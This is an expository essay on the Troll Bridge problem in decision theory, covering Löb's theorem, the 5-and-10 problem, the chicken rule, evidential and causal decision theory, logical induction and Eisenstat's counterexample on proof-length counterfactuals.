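# The Troll Bridge Problem and Whether Learning Resolves It

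## Background: agents that reason about their own choices

Troll Bridge is a problem in decision theory about an agent that can reason about its own reasoning. The agent would benefit from crossing a bridge, but a troll blows the bridge up if the agent crosses for a bad reason, such as faulty logic. Several otherwise sensible agent designs refuse to cross, because each can validly argue that crossing would show its own logic to be faulty. The problem comes from a small literature, mostly forum posts and their comment threads, on how a decision-maker should reason when it is part of the world it reasons about. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys that wider field. Demski and Garrabrant both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley that employed many of the people named below.

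Textbook decision theory treats a choice as an input to a function. The agent lists its actions, looks up what each leads to, and picks the best. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to playing a video game, where the player presses buttons from outside the game. An agent inside the world has no such function to consult. If it is a fixed program in a deterministic environment, it has only one possible output, and asking what would happen if it gave a different one means asking about something logically impossible. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) treats this as the central difficulty of the subject. The agent must imagine a deterministic part of the world doing something it does not do, and there is no satisfactory theory of how it should then imagine the rest of the world.

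One way to evaluate the other option from outside the agent is to replace the agent's program with one that takes that option, then run the world again. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, grants that this gives correct answers wherever the payoff depends only on the action. He sets it aside because he wants to understand agents that can recognise copies of themselves by deduction, and replacing one program leaves its copies elsewhere unchanged. Demski and Garrabrant also object that whoever replaces the program must already have separated the agent from the rest of the world, leaving a place for a substitute, and that making this separation is most of the difficulty.

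### Provability and Löb's theorem

The simplest agents in this literature reason in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard formal theory of the whole numbers. PA has axioms for addition, multiplication and mathematical induction. These are enough to express statements about programs and proofs, since both are finite strings of symbols and a number can encode any such string. For example, PA can express, and often prove, that a certain program outputs 5. It can also express statements about its own proofs. In what follows, □P denotes the arithmetical statement that PA proves P, and ⊥ denotes a contradiction such as 0 = 1. So □⊥ means that PA proves a contradiction, and ¬□⊥ means that PA is consistent.

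Anyone who trusts PA accepts, for every P, that if PA proves P then P is true. PA itself does not prove every such statement, written □P → P, where □P means that PA proves P. By Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, PA proves □P → P only when it also proves P. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner’s Dilemma via Löb’s Theorem*, by LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, states the theorem for any formal system that includes PA.

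The theorem rests on three facts about □, which logicians call the derivability conditions:

1. If PA proves P, then PA proves □P. (PA can check any actual proof.)
2. PA proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q). (PA can verify that proofs chain together.)
3. PA proves □P → □□P. (This is the first condition, carried out inside PA.)

Now suppose that PA proves □P → P. The proof of P uses a self-referential sentence S, which PA proves equivalent to □S → P ("if PA proves S, then P"). The diagonal lemma guarantees that such a sentence exists.

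1. One half of that equivalence is S → (□S → P), so PA proves this.
2. By the first two conditions, PA proves □S → (□□S → □P).
3. By the third condition, PA proves □S → □□S. Combined with the line before, this gives □S → □P.
4. PA proves □P → P by assumption, so it proves □S → P.
5. But □S → P is equivalent to S, so PA proves S.
6. By the first condition PA then proves □S, and line 4 turns that into P.

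Löb's theorem holds for any sentence P. If P is ⊥, the assumption □⊥ → ⊥ is the statement that PA is consistent, and the theorem yields Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: if PA proved its own consistency, it would prove a contradiction.

A Löbian proof establishes P by showing that a proof of P would make P true. Such proofs can be useful, although they sound like cheating. LaVictoire and colleagues study programs that play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma after reading each other's source code. Their program FairBot cooperates if PA proves that the opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. When FairBot meets a copy of itself, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look self-consistent. Let C be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. A proof of C would make FairBot cooperate, so PA proves □C → C. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves C, so the two programs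 cooperate.

### The 5-and-10 problem

In the 5-and-10 problem the same circle costs the agent money. An agent may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about how much it gets. It is a proof-based agent, meaning that it takes the action for which it can prove the best outcome (older posts call the design MUDT). Demski and Garrabrant write the universe U and the agent A as two short programs, each with access to the other's source code. In outline:

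```
U():
    if A() = 10, return 10
    if A() = 5,  return 5

A():
    search for a long time for a proof of some sentence
        "(A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)"
        where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10
    if the search finds one with x > y, return 5
    otherwise return 10
```

The agent ought to end up with the $10, because nothing true about this universe seems to favour the $5. Let P be the sentence "(A() = 5 → U() = 5) and (A() = 10 → U() = 0)". Its second half looks plainly false. But PA can argue as follows:

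1. Suppose PA proves P.
2. Then the agent's search, if it runs long enough, finds a proof with x > y, and the agent returns 5.
3. The universe therefore returns 5, which makes the first half of P true.
4. The agent does not return 10, so "A() = 10" is false. In logic an "if … then" statement with a false first part is true whatever comes after, so the second half of P is true as well.

So PA proves that if P is provable, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, PA also proves P. The agent's search finds this proof, and the agent takes the $5.

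The agent has found a spurious proof, meaning a valid proof that an action has a bad result, which exists only because the agent does not take that action. The agent cannot correct its belief by learning, because it never takes the $10 and so never sees the result. Demski and Garrabrant point out that people hold absurd beliefs of this kind too. Someone about to pick up the $10 might say that they would have to be blind to take the $5. That belief is harmless because it is about the worse option, whereas the formal agent can have its absurd belief about the better one.

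The weak point of the argument is step 2. *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, a forum post, objects that "the agent proves P" could mean either that a proof of P exists or that this agent's particular search finds it. Löb's theorem as stated establishes only that a proof exists. The objection is fair, but the gap can be closed. Benson-Tilsen gives his agents a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether a given sentence has a proof, which makes the two readings coincide. Agents with finite resources need versions of Löb's theorem for proofs of bounded length, so their search has to be long. LaVictoire and colleagues describe these versions as well known among logicians.

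Demski and Garrabrant admit that the code above is rigged, since the agent takes the $10 by default and the $5 if it finds a proof. An agent that treated both options alike and checked short proofs first would take the $10 here, because the genuine proofs are very short. But spurious proofs are also short, and they do not get much longer as the universe gets more complicated.

*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), by Vladimir Slepnev (posting as cousin_it), had already shown how this can happen. (UDT is updateless decision theory, the family to which these proof-based agents belong. Slepnev credits Benja Fallenstein with first seeing that spurious proofs threaten it.) His agent receives a proof from a separate proof-finder, checks it, and acts on it if it validly shows some action to be best. The proof-finder looks for a proof that action 1 yields 5 and that anything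 else yields at most 5. If such a proof exists, the agent takes action 1 and the claim comes true. By Löb's theorem, the proof therefore does exist, and the agent gets 5 when it could have had 10. If the branch of the universe that pays 10 contains a long computation, a non-spurious proof has to work through it, but the spurious proof can skip that branch entirely. Even a proof-finder not designed to mislead the agent can therefore find the spurious proof first, if it favours actions with short proofs. Slepnev adds that if the long branch pays 0 instead, the agent may choose correctly because of a spurious proof.

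Fallenstein (2013), in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, attributes the problem to comparing actions. An agent that needs only a proof that its chosen action reaches some goal, such as a utility of at least 7, is immune because it never relies on a claim about an action it does not take. A maximiser does rely on such claims, because it has to compare its options. Realistic agents that do not maximise can also be vulnerable. Fallenstein considers an agent that abandons a fallback option only if it proves that something else is better. Because this agent still compares two actions, a spurious proof about the fallback can lead it to choose the worse one.

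### The chicken rule

Vladimir Nesov proposed a patch, which Benson-Tilsen describes. Before the agent looks for proofs about payoffs, it checks for each action whether PA proves that the agent will not take it. If so, the agent takes that action at once. This rule is called "playing chicken with the universe", or the chicken rule for short.

This rule removes the spurious proof of P. From the universe's code, PA proves A() = 10 → U() = 10. If PA also proved A() = 10 → U() = 0, it would prove A() ≠ 10. The agent checks for such a proof and would respond by taking the $10, so PA would have proved something false. As long as PA proves only truths, then, it does not prove P. The rule is never triggered, and the agent finds the genuine proofs and takes the $10.

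We can carry out the last part of this reasoning from outside the agent, but PA cannot. An inconsistent PA would prove every sentence, so proving that some sentence has no proof would prove that PA is consistent, which PA cannot do if it is consistent. The agent, reasoning in PA, therefore cannot rule out that the rule will fire, and the Troll Bridge problem depends on this.

Benson-Tilsen shows that simple agents of this kind can hardly do without the rule. In his model, the agent has an ordered list of possible payoffs for each action. It stores the first payoff on the list that PA proves the action would bring, then takes the action with the highest stored payoff. A stored payoff can be wrong only if PA proves that the agent does not take the action, and in that case it is the first payoff on the list. The order of each list therefore matters. If the list for the $10 bill starts with 0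 and the list for the $5 bill starts with 5, then by his theorem the agent takes the $5. The agent is guaranteed to take the best action, whatever the true payoffs are, only if every list starts with the highest possible payoff. Any action that PA proves the agent will not take is then assigned that payoff, which is the chicken rule in another form.

Soares and Fallenstein's proof-based agent has that feature built in, because it tests outcomes from best to worst, but they are not satisfied with it. Suppose the agent uses the same procedure to judge a different program, which can choose High, Med or Low and always chooses Low. PA proves that this program does not choose Med, so PA also proves that if it chooses Med, it gets the best outcome. The procedure may then report Med as the program's best option, even though High would give a better outcome. The feature protects an agent's reasoning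 about itself but doesn't explain what "would happen" means.

Benson-Tilsen has his own reservations about the rule. The agent seems to be deliberately sabotaging its self-knowledge, and it is unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. The rule also does not carry over neatly to agents that work with probabilities.

### Evidential and causal decision theory

An agent must make most decisions without a proof of what each action will lead to, so it needs a way to work out what to expect from each one. Philosophers have two standard proposals for how to do this. Let o range over outcomes, and let u(o) be the utility of o.

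Evidential decision theory (EDT): choose the action a that maximises Σₒ P(o | a) · u(o)

Causal decision theory (CDT): choose the action a that maximises Σₒ P(o | do(a)) · u(o)

EDT uses the ordinary conditional probability of an outcome given that the agent takes the action. In Judea Pearl's notation, do(a) stands for an intervention. One draws a causal graph of the situation, cuts every link into the agent's action, sets the action to a, and works out the effects. Each sum is a counterfactual expectation, the utility the agent expects it would get if it took the action, whether or not it does. Writers on Troll Bridge use "CDT" loosely for any theory whose counterfactuals differ from conditional probabilities.

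The standard case where EDT and CDT disagree is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and a closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the closed box alone or take both. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has already put the million in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. Taking the closed box alone is strong evidence that the million is there, so an EDT agent values that choice at 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and taking both at 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. The EDT agent therefore takes only the closed box. A CDT agent reasons that the choice cannot change what the box already holds. If the chance that it holds the million is p, taking the closed box alone is worth $1,000,000p and taking both is worth $1,000,000p + $1,000, so the CDT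 agent takes both whatever p is.

The dispute matters for agents that are programs, because programs can be copied. Soares and Fallenstein consider two identical deterministic agents playing a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. CDT assigns a fixed probability p to the other agent cooperating, so it values cooperation at 2p and defection at 2p + 1, and defects. The copy does the same, so each gets 1. Soares and Fallenstein consider this a mistake because the two actions are logically linked, though not causally. They acknowledge that many decision theorists think defection is rational even here.

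EDT also seems to choose badly in some cases. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a trading agent that assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the agent perfectly finds out whether the scandal is real. The researcher then sends a demand for $100 million, with an explanation of the scheme, in just two cases: there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. Once the demand arrives, paying implies that there is no scandal, and refusing implies that there is one. EDT therefore pays the $100 million, although the payment does nothing to prevent a scandal. David Lewis called this kind of choice an irrational policy of managing the news. People disagree about whether an agent that refuses to cross the troll's bridge makes the same error.

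Self-knowledge also causes problems for EDT. If the agent is certain that it will not take a, then P(a) = 0, and the conditional probability P(o | a) is zero divided by zero. A little uncertainty makes the ratio well defined, but the agent can still choose badly. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of an agent that will almost certainly take the worse of two actions and will take the better one only if a cosmic ray strikes its circuits. If it takes the better action, its circuits have probably been damaged, so it should expect the consequences of that damage. The agent can therefore keep preferring the worse action indefinitely.

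### Logical uncertainty and logical induction

An agent that knew its own source code and every logical consequence of it would know its action in advance, but real reasoners do not know that much. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about a coin that landed out of sight from uncertainty about the 87,653rd digit of π. A reasoner has to observe the coin but can work out the digit by thinking. Uncertainty about the digit is called logical uncertainty, and ordinary probability theory cannot represent it. If the digit is in fact a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is a 7, and the laws of probability require a reasoner to be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

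Garrabrant and colleagues' solution is to treat probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner's probability for the sentence on day n is the price at which it will buy or sell that share. In the background, a slow deductive process publishes theorems. On day n, for instance, it might publish everything PA proves in at most n characters. Traders are computable strategies that see the history of prices and place orders, with running time that grows at most polynomially in n. Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem is published on day t, the trader has risked about t × 50 cents. Every later share costs 50 cents and is worth $1, so the trader's winnings grow without limit. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, by every valuation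 consistent with what the deductive process has published so far, is bounded below but not above. A logical inductor is a market that no such trader exploits. The price of "1 + 1 = 2" therefore cannot stay at 50 cents, or even at 99 cents, since a trader could then make a cent a day forever. The price of a sentence must tend to $1 once the deductive process has proved it, and to zero once the process has refuted it.

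A reasoner respects logic if it gives probability 1 to what it has proved and 0 to what it has refuted. The market criterion guarantees this only in the long run, so a statement's price may still be below 1 on the day after its proof appears.

Garrabrant and colleagues construct an algorithm that meets the criterion and prove that many other properties follow from it. If an efficient program can list a series of theorems, the inductor learns to give the nth theorem a high probability by day n, even when the proofs take far longer to find. The market can also price self-referential sentences, such as one that is true if and only if its own price is below 50 cents. A trader that bought this sentence below 50 cents and sold it at or above 50 cents would leave no price at which the market could settle. The criterion admits only traders whose orders vary continuously with prices, so a trader that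 switches from buying to selling must do neither at some price in between. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) give a short account of the same work in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, where they also list the inductor's strong trust in its own reasoning as one of its properties.

A logical inductor over PA keeps the probability of any sentence that PA can neither prove nor refute away from 0 and 1, however long it runs. If PA proves only truths, its consistency is such a sentence, so the inductor always leaves some probability on □⊥, which matters at the bridge.

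The algorithm is no practical tool. Its guarantees hold only in the limit, it uses its resources wastefully, and it makes no decisions. Logical inductor decision theory (LIDT) adds decisions in the most direct way. On day n the agent asks the inductor, for each action, what utility to expect conditional on the sentence "this agent takes this action today", and takes the action with the highest answer:

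choose the action a that maximises Eₙ(U | A = a)

Logical inductor decision theory (LIDT) is evidential decision theory (EDT) with a logical inductor's probabilities. It shares EDT's difficulty with actions the agent never takes, since bets on what follows from such an action are never settled and nothing corrects a bad estimate. For this reason LIDT usually includes forced exploration, in which the agent takes each action at some small fixed rate, whatever its expected value.

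Demski and Garrabrant think a good way to implement exploration is to have the agent do something else whenever it becomes too sure what it will do. This rule is a probabilistic version of the chicken rule. It also keeps the agent from predicting when it will explore. An agent that could recognize exploratory rounds might treat them as a special case and not apply what it learned from them to ordinary rounds.

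An agent can draw the wrong conclusion even from unpredictable exploration. Demski and Garrabrant describe an exploring agent that applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its source code. If the agent steals on an exploratory round, it may well benefit, because the interviewer cannot foresee the theft or does not think a one-off is worth punishing. If the agent stole regularly, it would not get the job, but the exploratory thefts give it no evidence of that.

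## The problem and its proof for an agent that acts on proofs

### A conjecture about proof length

If PA proves that an agent will not take the $10, then it also proves every sentence that begins "if the agent takes the $10, then …", sensible or absurd. At a Machine Intelligence Research Institute workshop, Scott Garrabrant suggested that proof length might distinguish the sensible sentences from the absurd ones. In the 5-and-10 problem, there is a short proof directly from the universe's code that taking the $10 yields $10, while any proof that it yields nothing has to depend on what the agent chooses.

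Garrabrant conjectures that, for two statements φ and ψ, if the shortest proof of φ → ψ is much shorter than the shortest proof of φ → ¬ψ, then ψ is a genuine counterfactual consequence of φ. This means that ψ would be true if φ were true. In Newcomb's problem, Garrabrant counts "the closed box is empty" as a genuine consequence of "I take both boxes", even for someone who will take only one.

He deliberately kept the conjecture informal. Nobody has a definition of a genuine counterfactual consequence, and a good one would by itself solve many open problems. He also left open what counts as "much shorter" and which formal system the proofs belong to. He did not fix the system because φ → ¬ψ might have no proof in PA but a very short one in a stronger system, and that short proof might be exactly why people doubt ψ. He did not want such a case to count against the conjecture. Most people at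 the workshop expected the conjecture to be false, but their attempts to refute it kept failing, and they began to call it the Trolljecture.

Sam Eisenstat then refuted it, in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. His universe pays 10, 0 or 5:

```
U():
    if A() = 1:
        if PA is consistent, return 10
        otherwise return 0
    otherwise return 5

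A():
    if PA proves "A() = 1 → U() = 10", return 1
    otherwise return 2
```

The agent needs only one test, because action 2 is certain to pay 5. Anyone who trusts PA will say that action 1 would have paid 10. But PA proves that it pays 0, by the following argument:

1. Suppose A() = 1. The agent takes action 1 only if its test succeeds, so PA proves "A() = 1 → U() = 10".
2. PA can check that the test succeeds, so PA also proves A() = 1.
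3. PA therefore proves U() = 10.
4. The universe pays 10 only if PA is consistent, so PA proves its own consistency.
5. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which PA can itself prove, PA is then inconsistent. The universe therefore pays 0.

(Eisenstat words this as a proof by contradiction. If one adds "A() = 1 and U() ≠ 0" to PA as an axiom, the resulting theory proves its own consistency, so it must be inconsistent.)

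PA does not prove the opposite claim, that action 1 yields something other than 0. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, so the agent's test would succeed and the agent would take action 1 and get 0. Proving that this never happens would amount to proving PA consistent.

So "action 1 yields 0" has a short proof, and "action 1 yields 10" does not. According to the conjecture, if the agent took action 1, it would get 0 and PA would be inconsistent. Eisenstat allows that our intuitions about such a world may be unreliable, and that we may do best to assign some probability to each outcome. He still finds it surprising that an account of counterfactuals would assign probability 1 to the less intuitive one.

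One possible objection is that the argument unfairly compares a short proof with one that does not exist. Eisenstat answers it by letting the agent search only proofs up to some length n. "A() = 1 → U() = 10" is then provable in PA by simulating the agent and checking that it does not take action 1. Any proof of this statement must be longer than n, since otherwise the agent would find it and take action 1. The proof that action 1 yields 0 is far shorter, because its length grows only with the logarithm of n.

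Eisenstat says the fault is in step 1, where we infer from the agent's action that its proof search succeeded. The inference is valid, but it runs from effect to cause. Pearl's interventions prevent such inferences in a causal graph, but Eisenstat knows of no good equivalent for logic.

Benja Fallenstein pointed to another counterexample, in which action 2 again yields 5. Action 1 yields 10 unless PA proves that the agent will not take it, in which case it yields 0. A proof-based agent with the chicken rule takes action 2 here, although action 1 would be better. The payoffs in this universe penalize the chicken rule directly, and their definition does not refer to consistency.

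Garrabrant had not specified the formal system, which left room for a reply. People believe that action 1 would yield 10 because they believe that PA is consistent, so one could add that belief to the premises. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* proposes a conjecture of this kind. Given "PA is consistent" and "A() = 1", U() = 10 has a short proof from the universe's code. The two premises contradict each other, so one can also derive U() = 0, but only by a longer proof that uses Gödel's theorem. The revised conjecture therefore gets this example right, but Eisenstat found a counterexample to it too. *Counterfactual Induction* nevertheless develops the idea by building proof-length counterfactuals into a variant of logical induction, which requires a more general notion of probability.

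### The troll and the bridge

Eisenstat's example became better known as a story. Demski (2019), in *Troll Bridge*, credits Eisenstat with the results and thinks, without being sure, that the story is Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's. An agent wants to get to the other side of a stream. It can cross a bridge or take a worse path through the water. A troll will blow up the bridge with the agent on it if, and only if, the agent crosses "for a dumb reason". For an agent that reasons in PA, the dumb reason is that PA is inconsistent. The agent gets +10 for crossing safely, −10 if the bridge blows up, and 0 for staying off it:

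```
U():
    if A() = cross and □⊥, return −10
    if A() = cross, return +10
    otherwise return 0
```

These are Eisenstat's payoffs with 5 subtracted and the result doubled. The agent is a proof-based agent that considers the possible payoffs from the best down:

```
A():
    if PA proves "A() = cross → U() = 10", return cross
    if PA proves "A() = not cross → U() = 10", return not cross
    if PA proves "A() = cross → U() = 0", return cross
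    if PA proves "A() = not cross → U() = 0", return not cross
    otherwise return not cross
```

Because the agent tests the best payoff first, this code contains a form of the chicken rule. If PA proved that the agent does not cross, the first test would succeed and the agent would cross.

### The proof

Let P be the sentence "A() = cross → U() = −10", or in words, "if the agent crosses, the bridge blows up". The following steps take place inside PA:

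1. Suppose □P, that is, PA proves that crossing gives −10.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. The code returns "cross" only if PA proves that crossing gives 10 or that crossing gives 0.
4. Either payoff is incompatible with −10, so PA proves that the agent does not cross.
5. PA then also proves "A() = cross → U() = 10", because the first part is false. So the agent's first test succeeds. PA can check this, so PA proves that the agent crosses.
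6. PA proves both that the agent crosses and that it does not, so □⊥.
7. The agent crosses and □⊥ holds, so the troll blows up the bridge and U() = −10.
8. Given □P, then, crossing leads to −10. This is the statement □P → P.

The remaining steps are about PA, from outside it:

9. Steps 1 to 8 are a proof in PA of □P → P. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
10. PA also proves that not crossing gives 0. If PA proves only truths, none of the agent's first three tests succeeds. The fourth does, and the agent stays off the bridge.

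Step 3 only requires finding the lines of code that could have produced the output given in step 2. This is possible even though no general method can determine what an arbitrary program will do, because the step concerns one particular program.

Demski's own version leaves a gap at steps 4 to 6. He infers that PA is inconsistent directly from the conflicting payoffs, on the grounds that 10 = −10 or 0 = −10. But PA could prove both "if the agent crosses, it gets 10" and "if the agent crosses, it gets −10" without contradiction, provided the agent does not cross. A commenter noticed the gap and then closed it with the argument in step 5. Another commenter closed it by arguing that if PA is consistent, the chicken rule ensures that PA cannot prove that the agent will stay off the bridge, yet PA has proved this in step 4. Both repairs depend on the chicken rule, which protects the agent from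 spurious proofs but also links crossing to inconsistency.

Demski also makes the suppositions in the opposite order. He first supposes that the agent crosses, and applies Löb's theorem while that supposition is still in force. A commenter whom he calls Stuart objected that this is not valid in general, because X → Y does not follow from X → (□Y → Y). If X is the sentence □Y → Y, for example, the premise is trivially true, but the conclusion is (□Y → Y) → Y, which PA does not prove for every Y. The proof above avoids the problem by supposing □P first and applying Löb's theorem only after both suppositions are discharged. The result is no weaker, because P already contains the condition that the agent crosses.

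### Does the proof confuse P with "P is provable"?

PA does not prove □P → P for every sentence P, so a reader may suspect that the proof slips from "PA proves P" to P without justification. If it did, the same reasoning would prove all sorts of nonsense. Let Q be the sentence "if the agent crosses, then 1 = 2", and suppose that PA proves Q and that the agent crosses. Much as before, PA turns out to be inconsistent, and so PA proves that 1 = 2. But "PA proves that 1 = 2" is a different statement from "1 = 2". The argument has shown only this:

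□Q → (A() = cross → □(1 = 2))

Löb's theorem would need the same line without the second □, so the argument stops there.

The troll blows up the bridge when □⊥ holds, so the agent gets −10 if PA proves a contradiction. PA can therefore prove □P → P for this particular P from the troll's code. The proof that FairBot cooperates with its copy uses FairBot's code in the same way. Neither proof requires PA to prove □P → P for every sentence P, and the agent at the bridge doesn't have to prove that PA is consistent.

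The proof can suppose both step 1 and step 2, even though they cannot both be true if PA is consistent. Another objection is that this makes anything derived from them untrustworthy, but supposing a statement does not require believing it, and steps 1 to 8 establish only what would follow if PA proved P. Logicians do the same when they prove that A implies ¬¬A by supposing A, then supposing ¬A, and deriving a contradiction. Forbidding such suppositions would also rule out much of ordinary mathematics, unless it could be recovered some other way.

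### What is odd about the result

A proof-based agent has a good reason to stay off the bridge. Crossing is safe only if PA is consistent. PA cannot prove its own consistency, and the agent does not act on what it cannot prove. Demski accepts the choice to stay off, but the agent's certainty that the bridge would have blown up looks wrong to him. A merely cautious agent would find no proof that crossing is good or bad, find a proof that staying off gives 0, and stay off. This agent instead has a proof that the bridge blows up if it crosses.

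The chicken rule was supposed to prevent beliefs like this. It works in the 5-and-10 problem because PA proves that taking the $10 yields $10, which conflicts with the spurious claim. At the bridge, PA does not prove that crossing gives 10, because that depends on PA's consistency. So P does not conflict with any such proof, and the chicken rule does not exclude it.

PA proves that the agent crosses if and only if PA is inconsistent. One direction follows from P, because the troll blows up the bridge only when □⊥ holds. For the other, an inconsistent PA proves everything, so the agent's first test succeeds and the agent crosses. PA cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that the agent doesn't cross. But it does rule out every case in which the agent crosses and PA is consistent. So when the agent assumes that it crosses and works out what follows, the bridge blows up in every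 remaining case.

The agent therefore reasons as though its choice could determine whether PA is consistent. Demski thinks this is arguably a mistake. PA is either consistent or not, whatever the agent does at the bridge.

Demski compares the problem to Smoking Lesion, a standard objection to evidential decision theory (EDT). In Smoking Lesion, a lesion makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. An EDT agent refuses to smoke because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. In Troll Bridge, inconsistent logic corresponds to the lesion, since it would make the agent cross and also make the troll blow up the bridge. The proof-based agent refuses to cross for much the same reason that the EDT agent refuses to smoke. According to Demski, both agents treat an action as if it were an observation, adding it to what they know and then looking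 at what the world is like. He is generally dissatisfied with how Smoking Lesion is set up, and has come to regard Troll Bridge as the real version of it. Not everyone agrees that the agent is mistaken in refusing to cross.

### The agent's default action

In a comment on *Troll Bridge*, Stuart suspected that the result came only from how Demski had written the agent. The last line of the code makes the agent stay off the bridge if all its tests fail. If that line said "cross" instead, the agent might cross without having proved anything about crossing, and step 3 of the proof would no longer hold.

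In the code above, however, changing the last line makes no difference. PA proves that not crossing gives 0, so the fourth test always succeeds if the agent reaches it. The agent therefore never reaches the last line, and PA can prove this.

Stuart also considered an agent with a longer list of tests, covering every possible payoff from the highest to the lowest, including −10. He thought this agent might cross after proving that crossing gives −10, so crossing would no longer imply that it had proved something better. Demski replied that this agent can also prove that not crossing gives 0. It therefore stops before testing the negative payoffs, and still crosses only if PA proves that crossing gives at least 0. Stuart agreed that the proof still works.

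The default does matter for an agent that runs fewer tests. Eisenstat's agent checks only whether PA proves that action 1 yields 10, and otherwise takes action 2. If its default were action 1, it would take action 1 whatever PA proved. Its action would then give no information about PA's consistency, so the argument that action 1 yields 0 would fail and the agent would get 10.

Demski replies to cases like this that if an agent reasons sensibly only with the right default, its designer needs a way to choose in advance a default that always works. He thinks this is probably impossible. He also points out that the troll can be changed to suit the agent. The troll is supposed to punish crossing for a dumb reason, and crossing merely because every test failed is hardly a good reason. The modified troll therefore blows up the bridge if PA is inconsistent or if the agent crosses by default.

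Demski had not checked the proof for this troll in detail, but the change is small. Suppose again that PA proves P and that the agent crosses. If it crosses by default, the new rule applies. If it crosses because PA proved that crossing gives 10 or 0, then PA is inconsistent, as before. The bridge blows up in both cases, so □P → P holds, and Löb's theorem gives P. The result is less paradoxical for an agent that does cross by default, such as the altered version of Eisenstat's agent, because the troll blows up the bridge under that agent and P is a correct prediction.

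Demski sees Troll Bridge as a way of criticising one decision theory at a time, so the troll should punish whatever that theory's own supporters would regard as bad reasoning. This is the reason for redesigning the troll for each agent, though doing so may seem unfair. For someone who thinks agents should judge actions by proofs, an inconsistent logic is a natural thing to punish.

With the changed troll, the bridge may blow up even if PA is consistent, so he can no longer object that the agent acts as if it controlled the consistency of PA. He still objects that the agent's reasoning is circular: it expects crossing to end badly because only faulty reasoning would lead it to cross, and it counts that reasoning as faulty because crossing ends badly.

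## Why uncertainty and experience do not by themselves get the agent across

An agent that acts only on proofs cannot take a small risk, however good the odds. An agent that works with probabilities has no proof that PA is consistent either, but it could judge that PA is very probably consistent and cross on that basis. In *Troll Bridge*, Demski argues that such an agent still refuses to cross, and that practice at crossing does not change this.

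### The probabilistic version

The agent's beliefs are now a probability distribution P over sentences. Demski first assumes logical omniscience, so P gives probability 0 to every sentence that PA refutes, however long the refutation. The agent follows evidential decision theory (EDT) and compares the utilities it expects conditional on each action. An expectation conditional on an action of probability 0 is undefined, so the agent also needs a form of the chicken rule:

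```
A():
    if P(cross) = 0, return cross
    if P(not cross) = 0, return not cross
    if E(U | cross) > E(U | not cross), return cross
    otherwise return not cross

U():
    if A() = cross and P(cross) = 0, return −10
    if A() = cross, return +10
    otherwise return 0
```

For this agent, the dumb reason to cross is the chicken rule. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because P(cross) = 0, but not if it crosses because crossing looks better.

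Let B be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". The argument takes place inside PA:

1. Suppose that PA proves B.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. According to its code, the agent crosses only if P(cross) = 0, or if both actions have positive probability and crossing has the higher expected utility.
4. If both actions have positive probability, E(U | cross) is exactly −10, because PA refutes "the agent crosses and gets something other than −10". PA also proves that staying off gives 0, so crossing does not have the higher expected utility.
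5. So P(cross) = 0, and the agent crossed because of the chicken rule.
6. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
7. So if PA proves B, then B is true.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves B, so the agent is certain of B. It expects −10 from crossing and 0 from not crossing, so it doesn't cross.

PA cannot rule out its own inconsistency, so the proof has to cover that case. In a reply to a commenter, Demski notes that "respecting logic" can mean giving probability 0 to whatever PA refutes, or giving probability 1 to whatever PA proves. If PA is consistent, an agent can do both. An inconsistent PA proves and refutes every sentence, so the agent would have to give everything probability 0 or everything probability 1. The proof above requires probability 0. If PA is inconsistent, P(cross) is then 0, so the chicken rule makes the agent cross and the bridge blows up, as B requires.

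The code also makes the agent stay off the bridge if the two expected utilities are equal. If the agent crossed on a tie instead, the troll could treat a tie as another dumb reason, and Demski says the proof would work in the same way.

### The size of the risk makes no difference

Suppose that the explosion costs the agent only 0.000001, and that the agent gives PA a 1% chance of being inconsistent. Suppose also that it gives some positive probability to every sentence that PA does not refute. The chicken rule then makes the agent cross exactly when PA is inconsistent. (If PA proved that the agent stays off, it could also prove that the rule makes the agent cross.) An ordinary calculation of the risk would take the 1% and weigh the two outcomes:

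0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 0.000001 ≈ 9.9

Staying off is worth 0, so crossing looks better by nearly 10. But an EDT agent does not use the 1% directly. It uses the probability that PA is inconsistent given that it crosses. An inconsistent PA would make it cross, and B tells it that it crosses in no other case. It therefore gives crossing a probability of 1%, and the whole of that 1% consists of cases in which PA is inconsistent:

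P(PA is inconsistent | cross) = 0.01 / 0.01 = 1

The agent expects −0.000001 from crossing, so it does not cross. If it gave PA a one-in-a-billion chance of being inconsistent, the ratio would still be 1. Raising the reward for a safe crossing to a million would not help either, because the agent assigns zero probability to a safe crossing.

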